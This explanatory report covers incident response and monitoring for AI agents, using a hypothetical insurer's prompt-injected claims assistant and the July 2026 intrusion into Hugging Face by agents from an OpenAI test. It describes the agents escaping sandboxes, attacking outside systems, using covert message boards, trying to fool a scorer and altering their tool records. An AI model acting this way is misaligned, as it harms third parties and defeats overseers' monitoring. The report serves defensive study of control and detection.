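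This depends on knowing which ten to end. The Japan AI Safety Institute judges readiness by how well an organisation can observe its AI system and how precisely it can control it. An organisation with good control but poor observation tends to overreact because it can't find the cause. If the insurer had no record of which sessions received the invoice, it might have to stop the assistant for everyone. The institute's document is a conceptual framework and doesn't test the idea, but the calculation above supports it.

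An attacker who learned what triggers automatic containment could also use harmless but suspicious-looking paperwork to make the insurer shut down its own service. Automatic steps should therefore be narrow, easy to reverse and limited in number. For example, after automatically ending 20 sessions in an hour, the system could page a person and throttle further suspicious sessions until that person responds. If it stopped acting on suspicious sessions after 20, an attacker could use up the limit before starting the real attack.

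Human approval avoids many of these mistakes, but it is slow, and an approver with two minutes to decide may have little more information than the rule used. A sensible compromise is for the SIEM to block the email tool in the suspect session immediately and ask a person to confirm or lift the block within 15 minutes. A person would have to order any wider action.

Suppliers are automating more of the response. Help Net Security reports that Abstract's SIEM uses triage decisions made by AI models in its automatic responses. Text that misleads a triage model could therefore trigger containment or prevent it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommends logging the actions of agents used in cyber defence and having a way to halt those agents, so the insurer would need a stop procedure for its defensive agents too.

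### Who may order a stop?

The time budget above allows five minutes to find someone with authority, but at three in the morning it could take much longer. The Coalition for Secure AI makes the incident commander accountable for taking a model offline. An engineer carries out the order, the legal team advises, and the communications team is kept informed. Microsoft notes that the commander doesn't need to be the responder with the most technical expertise.

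That division is clear, but waiting for legal advice would be costly during an active leak. Every five minutes of discussion allows ten agents another 150 actions. The insurer could settle the legal questions beforehand and write down who may order each step:

- The analyst on duty may end sessions, block a tool or revoke a credential without asking anyone.
- The incident commander may close egress, stop the agent or withdraw the model, and a named deputy has the same powers when the commander can't be reached within five minutes.
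- Restarting the agent or the model takes two people, one from security and one from claims.

Stopping an agent should be easier than restarting it, because a mistaken stop wastes some working time, while a mistaken restart can resume the attack. Staff also need to know that nobody will punish them for a reasonable false alarm, or they will wait until they are certain. The agent should have no part in these decisions. The Australian Signals Directorate says that designers or operators must decide when an action requires human approval.

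### When a control stops working

A control can also fail during an incident. If it fails open, requests go through unchecked, and if it fails closed, the system refuses them until the control works again. For example, if the policy decision point crashes and the database proxy fails open, handlers keep working but an intruder can read any claim. If the proxy fails closed, the data stays protected but the assistant becomes nearly useless.

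An attacker has a reason to crash a control whether it fails open, which removes the protection, or fails closed, which stops the service. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends fail-safe defaults, under which an agent stops and refers uncertain cases to a person. It also recommends keeping part of a service running when another part fails. For the claims assistant, searches of public policy wordings could fail open, because a leak would do no harm. Claim lookups, emails and payments should fail closed, with the old claims screen as a backup for handlers. That screen needs separate access checks, or handlers will be locked out of it in the same outage.

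The insurer also has to decide what happens when nobody answers an approval request. A request to send an unusual email should expire, leaving the email unsent, and a temporary block on a suspicious session should stay in place until someone reviews it.

### Which records to save first

Containment can destroy evidence. Ending a session may delete its container, its working folder and anything in memory. Before it ends the ten sessions, the insurer should pause them and save their records, starting with those that will disappear soonest:

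1. The memory, running programs and open connections of each container.
2. The working folder, the conversation history and any tool calls still waiting to run.
3. Cached answers and the current permissions of the agent and its user.
4. The exact invoice, standing instructions, access rules and model version in use, since somebody may soon change them.
5. The stored prompts and results, which the insurer normally deletes after 30 days.
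6. The events in the SIEM, which it keeps for 180 days.

Software has to save the first two items as soon as the alert fires, because a container that handles one request may last only seconds. Someone must suspend the usual deletion of the stored text. If the team can't pause a container quickly, it should end the session anyway and accept the loss of evidence, since each minute of delay could expose another customer.

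The Australian Signals Directorate recommends requiring a person's approval before any request to delete logs is carried out. This matters most when the agent under investigation could request the deletion. The saved files will contain diagnoses and details of security weaknesses, so only authorised investigators should have access. Nelson and colleagues also point out that reading evidence later may require particular hardware and software. For a model, that could mean keeping the old weights and a server able to run them.

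### Removing the cause and restoring the service

Deleting the invoice from the document index removes the immediate trigger. The insurer must also delete the invoice's embedding, any cached answers based on it, and any summaries or agent memories that repeat the hidden instruction. If the instruction remains in a shared file, the incident can recur.

One clean run isn't enough to test the repair, because a model's behaviour varies from run to run. Suppose the hidden instruction still works in 20% of runs. The chance that ten test runs all look clean is then 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The insurer would need 21 runs to bring that chance below 1%.

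Nelson and colleagues recommend looking for underlying causes as well. The invoice worked because the assistant could email any address, so the lasting fix is to let it email only the address on file. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests using Causal Analysis using System Theory, a method for finding causes across the whole system. In this case, investigators might find that the security team had proposed the address rule months earlier and the claims department had rejected it as inconvenient.

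The assistant can then return in stages. It might have read-only access on the first day, send emails with a handler's approval for the next week, and regain its full rights if no problems appear. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends checking performance, safety and legal compliance before a system goes back into use.

Restoring the software doesn't undo the agent's actions, and some can't be undone, as in the gym-booking case. The insurer should use the traces to list every email the ten agents sent and every database change and payment they made, then correct what it can. For the leaked injury notes, it can warn the customers and ask the recipient to delete the notes.

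### Reporting

The team should start reporting before recovery ends. Nelson and colleagues distinguish four kinds of communication: coordination among the people handling the incident, formal notification of affected customers and regulators, public statements, and voluntary sharing with other organisations. The notifications may have legal deadlines, so the insurer should record 14:26 as the time it first confirmed the leak.

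The Australian Signals Directorate points to CISA's AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook for voluntary information sharing. Other insurers may receive paperwork from the same repair shop, and a description of the hidden instruction, without any customer data, would let them search their own document indexes for it.

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a review that avoids blame and gives each improvement an owner and a deadline. The insurer's review should record when the alert fired, when an analyst opened it, when someone ordered the block and when the last agent stopped. If the alert was in a queue for 14 of the 30 minutes, a faster detector would have made little difference.

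## How do operators check that the controls still work, and who requires it?

The alert at 14:02 fired because the gateway's records were still reaching the SIEM and the rule still matched them. If either the log feed or the rule had broken a month earlier, the claims assistant would have kept emailing injury notes and nobody at the insurer would have noticed. The insurer therefore needs regular evidence that each control is in place and works.

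*Information Security Continuous Monitoring (ISCM) for Federal Information Systems and Organizations* (Dempsey, Chawla and colleagues, 2011), also known as NIST SP 800-137, is the standard US text on checking that controls still work. It defines continuous monitoring as "maintaining ongoing awareness of information security, vulnerabilities, and threats" to support decisions about risk. "Continuous" means often enough for those decisions, and Dempsey and colleagues point out that all data collection happens at intervals. The right interval differs between controls, according to the text of the matching federal control in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-7*.

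Dempsey and colleagues consider a control effective if it is correctly implemented and adequate to the threat. A firewall that blocks exactly what the security plan lists is correctly implemented, but it is inadequate if the plan overlooked the shared file store. They want every control assessed regularly, including those that no tool can check, such as a requirement that the deputy incident commander answer the phone at night.

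### Five ways to test a control

The simplest test compares the live configuration with an approved copy. Every hour, a script could read the network policies, access rules, tool list and standing instructions, and raise an alert if any differs from the approved version. The NSA also recommends storing a hash of each model release in a tamper-proof location, which would let the same script detect swapped weights. An hourly comparison finds a lasting change after half an hour on average. It misses a change made at 10:05 and reversed at 10:50, so the insurer still needs the change log. It also can't find a mistake in the approved copy. For example, an empty network rule written for the wrong format would match its approved copy at every check while letting all traffic through.

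Somebody has to try the connection to find that mistake. A test program in the complaints agent's segment could try to reach the claims database every night. The connection should fail, a record of the refusal should reach the SIEM, and the right alert should fire. The program should also make one permitted connection, because if it had lost network access, it would report every boundary as closed.

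The insurer's 40 workloads have 1,560 directed paths between them, of which segmentation permits 172. Testing the 1,388 paths it should block takes 23 minutes at one second each, so the insurer can test them all nightly on the port each service uses. Testing all 65,535 ports on each of those paths would take almost three years. These tests also miss indirect routes through shared stores, which only the path count finds.

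The same method works for access rules and cell labels. The insurer could create a fictitious injury claim and a test handler account without medical clearance, then use the account to ask the assistant about the claim each morning. The test passes only if the diagnosis is absent from the model's input. Checking only the answer could miss a failure, because the model might receive the diagnosis but leave it out of that day's answer.

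Planted credentials and files cover places that nobody thought to test. For example, the insurer could leave a fake database password in a configuration file on the model server. The password opens nothing, but any attempt to use it raises an alert. Since no legitimate program needs the password, such an alert is far more likely to be real than one from a behavioural baseline. A backup program, or an agent told to tidy a folder, may open a planted file for harmless reasons, so trying the password is much stronger evidence of misuse than reading the file. OpenAI's plans after the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face include both probes and tripwires.

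If nobody touches the planted password, that proves little. Suppose an intruder finds 20 passwords, two of them planted, and tries five at random:

chance of trying at least one planted password = 1 − (15 × 14) / (20 × 19) ≈ 45%

If five of the 20 are fakes, the chance rises to about 81%. The chance is lower if the intruder can recognise the fakes.

Operators can test the detection rules by replaying a past incident. The insurer can keep the raw records of the email incident, update the timestamps to the present, and send the records through a test copy of the SIEM every week and after each change to a parser or rule. If the "medical data may have left" alert doesn't fire, something has broken between parsing and correlation. The replay should start from raw records, because already normalised events skip the parser and would hide a fault there. Even a perfect score shows only that the rules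 catch known attacks, and Canale's tuned rules did far worse on new types.

Replay also doesn't test how people respond. Once or twice a year, the insurer could run an unannounced exercise on the live system in which the assistant emails fake medical data to an address the insurer secretly owns. This would show whether an analyst opens the alert and whether anyone can stop the assistant.

The last test is an alarm for a log source that goes silent, like the claims database that stopped sending records on a Tuesday. The gateway averages 28 events a second, so even one silent minute during office hours is suspicious. Silence is harder to interpret when a source sends few records. If a tool sends six records an hour at random times, the chance of an hour with none is e⁻⁶, or about 0.25%. With 40 such tools and an alarm after each silent hour, the insurer would get more than two false alarms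 a day. If each source also sends a small record every minute, called a heartbeat, the alarm no longer depends on how often the tool is used. But heartbeats can continue after somebody turns off query logging, so a better check is to run a test query every hour and confirm that its record arrives.

### Four measures

**Detection coverage** is the share of a defined list of attacks that the SIEM detects. Suppose the insurer lists 50 techniques and has rules tagged for 40 of them, and the rules for 30 fired in last month's replay. Coverage is 80% if we count techniques with rules and 60% if we count techniques detected in the test. Only the second figure measures whether the rules work, and both figures depend on who chose the 50 techniques.

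**Time to detect** runs from the attacker's first harmful action to detection, and **time to contain** runs from detection to the end of the harm. Organisations disagree about which event counts as detection. In the injury-note incident, the first email left at 14:01, the alert fired at 14:02, an analyst confirmed it at 14:26 and somebody ordered the stop at 14:31.

| Detection counts from | Time to detect | Time to contain |
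|---|---|---|
| The alert | 1 minute | 29 minutes |
| The analyst's confirmation | 25 minutes | 5 minutes |

A supplier can therefore advertise one-minute detection or five-minute containment for the same half-hour leak, so the total time is the better figure to compare. Average detection times also make defences look better than they are, because they leave out attacks that nobody detects. If the insurer detects eight of ten staged attacks in about two minutes each and misses the other two, "eight of ten within five minutes" is a fairer summary than "two minutes on average".

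**Share of agents inventoried** is the number of registered agents divided by the number that exist. The second number is unknown, since people tend not to announce the agents they forgot to register. The insurer can estimate it from two separate lists, as ecologists do when they count fish by tagging some and catching a second batch. If the register holds 60 agents, a scan of network records finds 50, and 40 appear in both, then:

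estimated total = 60 × 50 / 40 = 75

The register would then cover about 80% of the agents. The two lists together contain 70, so about five agents are probably in neither. The estimate assumes that being in one list doesn't affect the chance of being in the other. A developer who avoids the register may also avoid the company network, in which case the true total is higher.

*AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) proposes finding unregistered AI systems automatically, from the telemetry that developers already send to two commercial tools for debugging model calls. This would catch a forgotten experiment that became a product, but not an agent that runs on somebody's personal account and reports to neither tool, which is arguably the more worrying case.

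### What the law requires

Most of this testing is voluntary for a private company. US federal agencies must by law assess their controls as often as the level of risk requires and at least once a year, under a 2002 act that Dempsey and colleagues cite. For private companies, the most relevant law on AI systems is the EU's AI Act, but its main duties on logging and monitoring cover only systems it classes as high-risk. In insurance, those are systems for assessing risk and setting prices in life and health cover. An assistant that helped to price health policies would therefore be high-risk, but one that looks up motor claims probably would not.

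The Act divides the duties between a system's provider and its deployer. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses it. An insurer that builds its own assistant can be both.

| Article | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it records events automatically throughout its lifetime |
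| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, report risks and serious incidents |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs once it is in use |

The six-month minimum is the only precise number here. Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their biometrics. Article 26 ties monitoring to the provider's instructions for use, so if the instructions are vague, the monitoring duty is too. The European Commission's *Article 26* summarises the deployer's other duties, including competent human oversight and control of input data. None of the four articles requires a deployer to test a closed boundary or replay an attack.

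Six months is between 181 and 184 days, so the insurer's 180-day retention period would fall just short for a high-risk system. The insurer should also ask its lawyers whether the prompt text it deletes after 30 days counts as an automatically generated log. Under the wording published by activeMind.legal, other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, can override the six-month minimum, so keeping everything for six months isn't necessarily safe. Under the same text, financial institutions meet the monitoring duty if they follow their sector's governance rules. An EU insurer would probably qualify, and its existing rules would then matter more than the general wording.

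White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amendment changing the dates took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to apply. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, those duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, in areas such as employment and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Some systems already on the market also have a grace period. The delay covers most of the Act's third chapter, which contains Articles 12, 19 and 26. Article 72 is in the ninth chapter, so a provider should check its date separately.

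### What governments advise

The guidance that the NSA published with CISA and other agencies in April 2024 is a sensible starting point, but it is only advice. CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* "encourages" organisations to apply the guidance where relevant. The guidance is for organisations that run somebody else's model on their own premises or in a private cloud, and does not cover companies that only use an AI service hosted by others.

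The guidance covers most of the controls in general terms. It recommends zero trust, firewalls with lists of permitted connections, and logs of inputs, outputs, intermediate states and errors. For testing, it recommends scanning continuously for tampering with models and their host systems, fully evaluating each model update before it goes live, and having outside experts attack the system before launch. It sets no retention period for logs or test frequency, so a company that tests once and one that tests nightly could both claim to follow it.

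NIST is working on two more detailed documents, both still drafts. The first, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), gives each outcome in NIST's general security framework, such as keeping an inventory of software, a proposed priority from 1 to 3 for AI systems. Tracking the actions that AI systems take and mapping network traffic both have priority 1. Megas and colleagues would sort the traffic into four groups: traffic from staff, from ordinary automated programs, from AI systems and from outside. They would also log AI traffic separately, so that an analyst can quickly tell whether a person or an AI system started an incident. The insurer could do this easily, since the claims assistant already has its own identity.

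The second document is a series of overlays, each of which adapts controls from NIST's general catalogue to one type of system. The latest text, from NIST (2026), is an outline for AI that makes predictions, such as maintenance forecasts or the screening of job applicants. It explains 11 controls in detail and lists dozens more. The section on least privilege is helpful for the claims assistant because it suggests giving each model service and monitoring agent its own identity. The most concrete instruction on timing is to scan for vulnerabilities at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its pipeline, and at intervals that the organisation chooses. The outline is a poor starting point for a beginner because it assumes that the organisation already has NIST's standard set of controls for systems of moderate importance.

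| | NSA | Megas and colleagues | NIST outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Advice, final | Advice, preliminary draft | Advice, early outline |
| Records and alerts | What to log, without formats or periods | Separate logs for AI traffic | Real-time monitoring worked out, event logging only listed |
| Access checks | Zero trust, strong sign-in | Least privilege for agents | Least privilege worked out |
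| Segmentation | Permitted-connection lists, isolated weights | Limits on which networks agents can reach | Prevention of data theft worked out, partitioning only listed |
| Labels on data | Not named | Inventories of data and its origin | Tagging of personal data only listed |
| Tests of controls | Outside attacks before launch | Adversarial tests for AI used in defence | Data-theft tests worked out, penetration testing only listed |

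None of the three extends to labelling each cell. Both NIST projects are moving slowly. NIST planned to publish the first full overlay for comment by the end of June 2026, but its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, updated on 20 October, still offers the January outline as the document to download. *Cyber SI Profile*, the renamed page for the first project, lists that project's draft as under review after three working sessions in April and May. The new names follow an executive order that makes federal agencies write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".

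NIST has proposed overlays for single and multiple agents but has not published a draft of either. It hopes to finish the whole series in 2027 if it has the resources, and says organisations "are not required to use the provided overlays". Until then, the insurer will get more help from the guidance on agents that the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies issued in May 2026. That guidance is also advisory, but it deals with cases the older documents barely cover, such as an agent that asks to delete its own logs.

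### Does this evidence show security or only compliance?

An insurer could satisfy Article 26 on log retention by writing every record to a disk that nobody searches. Its auditor would find six months of logs and record compliance, but the logs would not stop the injury notes from getting out. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, written for privacy professionals before the dates moved, similarly criticises companies that present an organisation chart as proof of human oversight. Real evidence would include a named reviewer, the authority to intervene, a trigger for doing so and a record of what happened when the system went wrong.

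Bandara and colleagues blame manual audits. They estimate that collecting evidence takes more than 100 hours per audit, much of it spent on screenshots that may be out of date by the time the auditor sees them. They propose having software collect the evidence continuously. Although this keeps the evidence current, the software is designed to read settings but not prompts or other content. Like a manual check, an automated check that a network policy exists would pass the empty rule that lets everything through. The paper describes a concept, and one author's contact address appears to belong to a compliance-software venture, so its claim to be a "categorical architectural shift" needs stronger support.

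The objection therefore holds for evidence that a setting, document or log exists, whether a person or a tool collects it. It is much weaker against evidence from attempts to get past a control. If a test program in the complaints segment tried and failed to reach the claims database last night, that boundary was closed to that program at the time, and paperwork alone could not have produced that result. Dempsey and colleagues meant this kind of change when they wrote of moving from "compliance-driven" to "data-driven" risk management.

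Attempts can also become a formality. A team that knows the 50 techniques on the list will write rules for those 50, which raises coverage without improving security against anything else. Regular tests mostly show that a control still does what its designers intended, but effectiveness as Dempsey and colleagues define it also requires the design to be adequate. Checking that takes people who try something new, so the outside experts that the NSA recommends should come back after major changes and choose their own targets. NIST's *Assessing ISCM Programs* offers criteria for reviewing the monitoring programme itself.

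The insurer should also be suspicious if every test passes for a year. Perhaps nothing broke, but the tests may be unable to detect a broken control. The insurer can easily check by deliberately breaking a control in a test copy of the system, for example by deleting one firewall rule, and seeing whether the next morning's results show a failure.

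## What did the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face show?

A control can pass every test and still make no difference if nobody acts on its alerts. In July 2026, AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's monitoring had raised an alert about another run of the same test, but staff investigated and let that run continue.

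OpenAI was running a research test, so its side of the case applies to deployed AI systems only by analogy. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran without the filters, standing instructions and automatic review of risky tool calls that OpenAI's products use. Hugging Face was running ordinary production machines, which process files that strangers upload, much as the insurer's document index takes in paperwork from repair shops.

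### What OpenAI was testing

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent receives a known software flaw and must build a working attack that retrieves a secret string. OpenAI ran the agents in separate sandboxes, closed environments with no direct internet access. The agents still needed to install software, which they got from a shared internal package service, JFrog's Artifactory. They crossed the sandbox boundary mainly through flaws in that service.

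An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the intrusion, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells in a version with full safeguards, did the rest.

Some of the tasks were probably impossible. No model has solved 198 of them, and OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed with each other, although they are only 22% of the test. Agents that worked longer were also more likely to join the discussions. A deployed agent can face an impossible task too, for example if a handler asks the claims assistant to email a customer who has no address on file. A long run with many refused calls is therefore worth an alert, even if no single call looks dangerous.

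### Alerts and decisions at OpenAI

| Date | Signal | What staff found | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team's own observation | An agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | No response reported |
| 27 June | Alert for a port sweep | Agents using the package service as a message board and a route to other machines | Let the run continue |
| 5 July | Alert after the package service failed | Signs that someone had gained administrator control of the service | Rebuilt it with partial fixes and resumed tests on 7 July |
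| 19 July | Alert for unusual identity-related calls | A link to the same test and, a day later, to Hugging Face | Stopped the tests and contained the damage |

Missing the May observation may have done the most harm. The research model was still in training, and agents in its training runs had an unintended message board and internet access. OpenAI found that training sometimes rewarded improvised communication between agents, which probably made the idea of communicating this way more obvious to the model in July.

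A port sweep checks which network ports on a group of machines respond. It is easy to excuse in a test of hacking skills, but the on-call staff had also found the message board, and OpenAI had meant to keep those agents apart. OpenAI doesn't explain why the staff advised against stopping the run on 27 June.

By then, agents had held administrator rights on the package service since the previous evening and had created two administrator accounts. OpenAI's report mentions no alert for either account. A fixed rule that flags any new administrator account with no matching request from a person could have caught both, and such a rule needs no baseline of normal behaviour.

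Heavy traffic from the agents brought the service down late on 4 July. The next day, responders found signs of a takeover, saved the service's storage for investigators and revoked the agents' credentials. They had a rebuilt version online in under six hours. They also removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the routes the agents had used. These fixes had some effect, since three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on 6 July.

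But the fixes did not address how agents were communicating. OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although the staff who handled the June alert had seen it. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet again, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC and concerned OpenAI's own systems, which agents were still attacking. Responders began to stop the tests at 17:37. Between those times, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors, and took control of a host machine.

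Early on 20 July, responders shut down six pods that the agents had created, disabled 311 repositories used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts. OpenAI then blocked ExploitGym from running. It also initially cut off all outgoing traffic from the research sandboxes, and later removed the package service from them. Such broad measures made sense against intruders with 22 administrator accounts, but would be hard to justify for one hijacked claims assistant.

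By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload on that family of models was stopped, but on 29 July OpenAI found and shut down another saved version that was still in light use. An incomplete inventory can undermine a stop order as well as monitoring.

The published times allow a rough calculation of the delays:

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Port-sweep alert, 27 June | First leak from Hugging Face's production systems, 11 July | 14 days |
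| Rebuilt package service goes online, 6 July | Agents reach the internet again, 8 July | 47 hours |
| First leak, 11 July | Last recorded action in the intrusion, 13 July | 58 hours |
| Last recorded action, 13 July | OpenAI's identity alert, 19 July | 5 days 22 hours |
| Identity alert, 19 July | Responders begin to stop the tests | 5 hours 34 minutes |

If OpenAI reported only the last row as its time to contain, its response would look reasonably quick, even though the intrusion at Hugging Face had been over for almost six days by then.

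### What Hugging Face detected

The main account from Hugging Face's side is the company's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). According to its summary, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company recovered about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July. The count includes the agents' preparations on other companies' systems. A summary by the IT company noze, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, gives the daily totals, which peaked on Saturday 11 July at 7,677 actions, or 44% of the total.

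The first leak came at 04:38 UTC that morning, when a production machine processed a malicious file and returned some of its own secrets. Agents ran their first command on a production machine that afternoon. Within 13 hours, they had administrator access across several clusters.

Ordinary mistakes in managing identities made the intrusion much worse. noze reports that one shared credential had administrator rights on several internal clusters because it was set up incorrectly. Agents also found a key for signing identity tokens and another for the company's private network. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that the intrusion relied mostly on exposed service credentials, and recommends least privilege and short-lived credentials. This conclusion is convincing for Hugging Face's side, but OpenAI's boundary failed partly because of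 previously unknown flaws in the package service, which better credentials would not have removed.

Published accounts of how Hugging Face detected the intrusion seem to conflict. Hugging Face's first notice, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), credits a system that uses language models to triage security records, and says that correlating several signals exposed the attack. By noze's reading of the later timeline, the SIEM and other tools produced signals, but nobody raised their severity or combined them while the attack was under way. Both accounts can be true if the correlation came late. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on Monday 13 July, after they had made most of their progress over the weekend.

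One of the company's fixes supports this reading, because it changed its alerting so that a severe signal now pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The company also closed the two routes through which hostile files had run code, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and tightened the rules on what may run in its clusters.

Other records helped Hugging Face determine afterwards what the agents had done. It used network flow logs to rule out bulk copying of one internal database, which agents had read but not changed. It also ruled out tampering with its published software, which still matched the expected hashes. Hugging Face concluded that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets, apparently linked to ExploitGym and a similar test called CyberGym. It also concluded that the only customer records they had read were operational data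 about searches. According to OpenAI's report, agents also copied four of Hugging Face's private code repositories.

The evidence was hard to read because the agents had encrypted much of their traffic. noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators found after decoding the traffic. Hugging Face used language models to analyse the records in hours instead of days. The hosted models it tried first blocked the work because their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator's request from an attacker's. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials to an outside provider. The insurer could avoid the same delay by testing a local model on old incident records before it needs one.

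### How the two companies matched their records

Neither company saw the whole sequence of events. Hugging Face could see an intruder in its clusters but didn't know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI had the agents' reasoning and messages but didn't know for a week that they had attacked anyone.

Part of the evidence came from a third place, an outside sandbox that the agents had worked from and that belonged to a customer of the cloud company Modal. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from this sandbox and matched them with its own platform logs.

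The link to OpenAI emerged almost by accident. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another outside service. They asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. According to Willison's timeline, which is based on OpenAI's conference talk, Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them because of the attack. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the network name of OpenAI's package service and the same outside storage account. These three matching identifiers are much stronger evidence of a link than similar times would have been.

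OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the disclosed breach affected its data. The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters report, puts the companies' first communication about the hack on or around 20 July, after Hugging Face had contained the hack and the FBI had learned of it. OpenAI said the report contained several inaccuracies but didn't identify them.

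Trace identifiers usually stop at the boundary of a company's own systems, so other organisations will usually have to match records as these two did, by credentials, machine names and accounts. Two companies can check whether they hold the same long random credential without revealing it, by each computing its hash and comparing the results, because nobody can realistically guess such a credential from its hash. This is another reason for the insurer to log a fingerprint of each credential it issues.

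### One credential and one service

OpenAI deliberately had many of its research workloads share one credential for the package service, since every agent needed to install software. But the credential had the weaknesses of any shared account, and in June agents also used it as a starting point for getting administrator rights.

Removing it from new workloads was sensible but not enough. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the July message board needed only the permissions for installing packages. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report is the only independent review of the agents' behaviour. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts and the contents of the main message board.

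The package service did not keep its users' activity separate. Agents in different sandboxes noticed traces of each other's package requests, and then began to leave messages on purpose. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the service between 8 and 13 July. The service connected about 1.4 million directed pairs of agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate, by the path count used earlier for segmented networks.

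This was a failure of horizontal segregation. Making such a service read-only, as suggested earlier for a shared file store, may not be enough, because one user's requests can still leave traces that another user can see. Giving each run its own copy avoids this but uses more storage and slows installation.

About 700 of the 1,200 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part, although many of them had noted in their reasoning that it was outside their task. On the afternoon of 11 July, a SIEM that compares each agent with its peers would therefore have flagged an agent that kept to its own task as the anomaly.

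The reports differ on what the agents were looking for. Hugging Face inferred that they wanted the test's solutions, and OpenAI also describes an attempt to cheat by finding answers. Wijk and colleagues think the main aim was to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that agents with impossible tasks could fool it. Their explanation is the most persuasive of the three because they had access to the agents' messages and written reasoning. The distinction mattered little to Hugging Face's defenders, since both aims led to the same private datasets.

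### Could investigators trust the agents' records?

The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts for signs of cheating. OpenAI hadn't built that check, but agents still worked on ways to defeat it. In 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, Wijk and colleagues found tool calls where the recorded command differed from the one that ran. All of these calls were small tests. The true share is probably higher, because the language model used to search the transcripts missed at least one known case.

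OpenAI states that no attempt it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. This seems to conflict with the 96 transcripts, but the statement comes from a passage about the models' behavior in training, so it may refer to different runs. Either way, the altered transcripts are a good reason to keep a second record outside the agent's control.

The review has other limits. The team spent six days at OpenAI, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text. The team says OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions without the report saying so. They had far too much material to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The review's scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes. The account of the alerts and decisions therefore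 still depends almost entirely on OpenAI.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's August report describes dozens of changes. These bear most directly on monitoring and segmentation:

| Change | Failure it addresses | State in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent layers of network isolation, at the sandbox and at the cluster | A single flawed service gave agents a way out | In place for high-risk workloads |
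| More sensors on host machines | Agents took control of machines | Installation under way |
| Monitoring of the models' written reasoning, with pages at any hour | Signs of trouble in training and tests went unnoticed | In use and expanding |
| A pause if staff can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes | Staff let the June run continue | Expected of the teams |
| A tool that stops tests by type, agent or task | Stopping the tests took hours | In development |

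A second network layer adds protection only if it doesn't share a weakness with the first. If both layers had allowed traffic to the same package service in July, a flaw in that service could have opened a route through both. OpenAI's decision to isolate, restrict or replace such services is therefore at least as important as the second layer. The new sensors need similar care, because agents read credentials for the old ones on 19 July.

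The 30-minute rule is the clearest response to what went wrong in June, when staff had no instruction to stop a run they couldn't explain. OpenAI now expects staff who are paged to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It is also building a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page. Pausing by default suits a research test because the main loss is time. The insurer could apply the same rule to one suspicious session, but stopping the whole assistant would first require the cost comparison made earlier.

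Agents can still do a lot in half an hour. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing, so the two stages together could take an hour. At the average rate for 11 July, the agents would take about 320 actions in that time. That morning, working production credentials appeared on the message board 26 minutes after the first leak from Hugging Face. A pause would have stopped the agents, but the credentials would have stayed valid until Hugging Face revoked them, so a pause should also trigger a search for anything already stolen.

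For deployed systems, OpenAI's tests of its production safeguards are more relevant. In early experiments, the agents' tendency to break into systems outside the task could fall by more than a factor of 100 when they ran with the instructions and software used in OpenAI's products. A separate reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the transcripts OpenAI tested it on. The results are encouraging, but they come from the supplier, which designed the first experiment after the incident. If 700 agents joined an attack without the safeguards, a hundredfold drop would still leave about seven, and in the incident a single agent posted the first set of working credentials.

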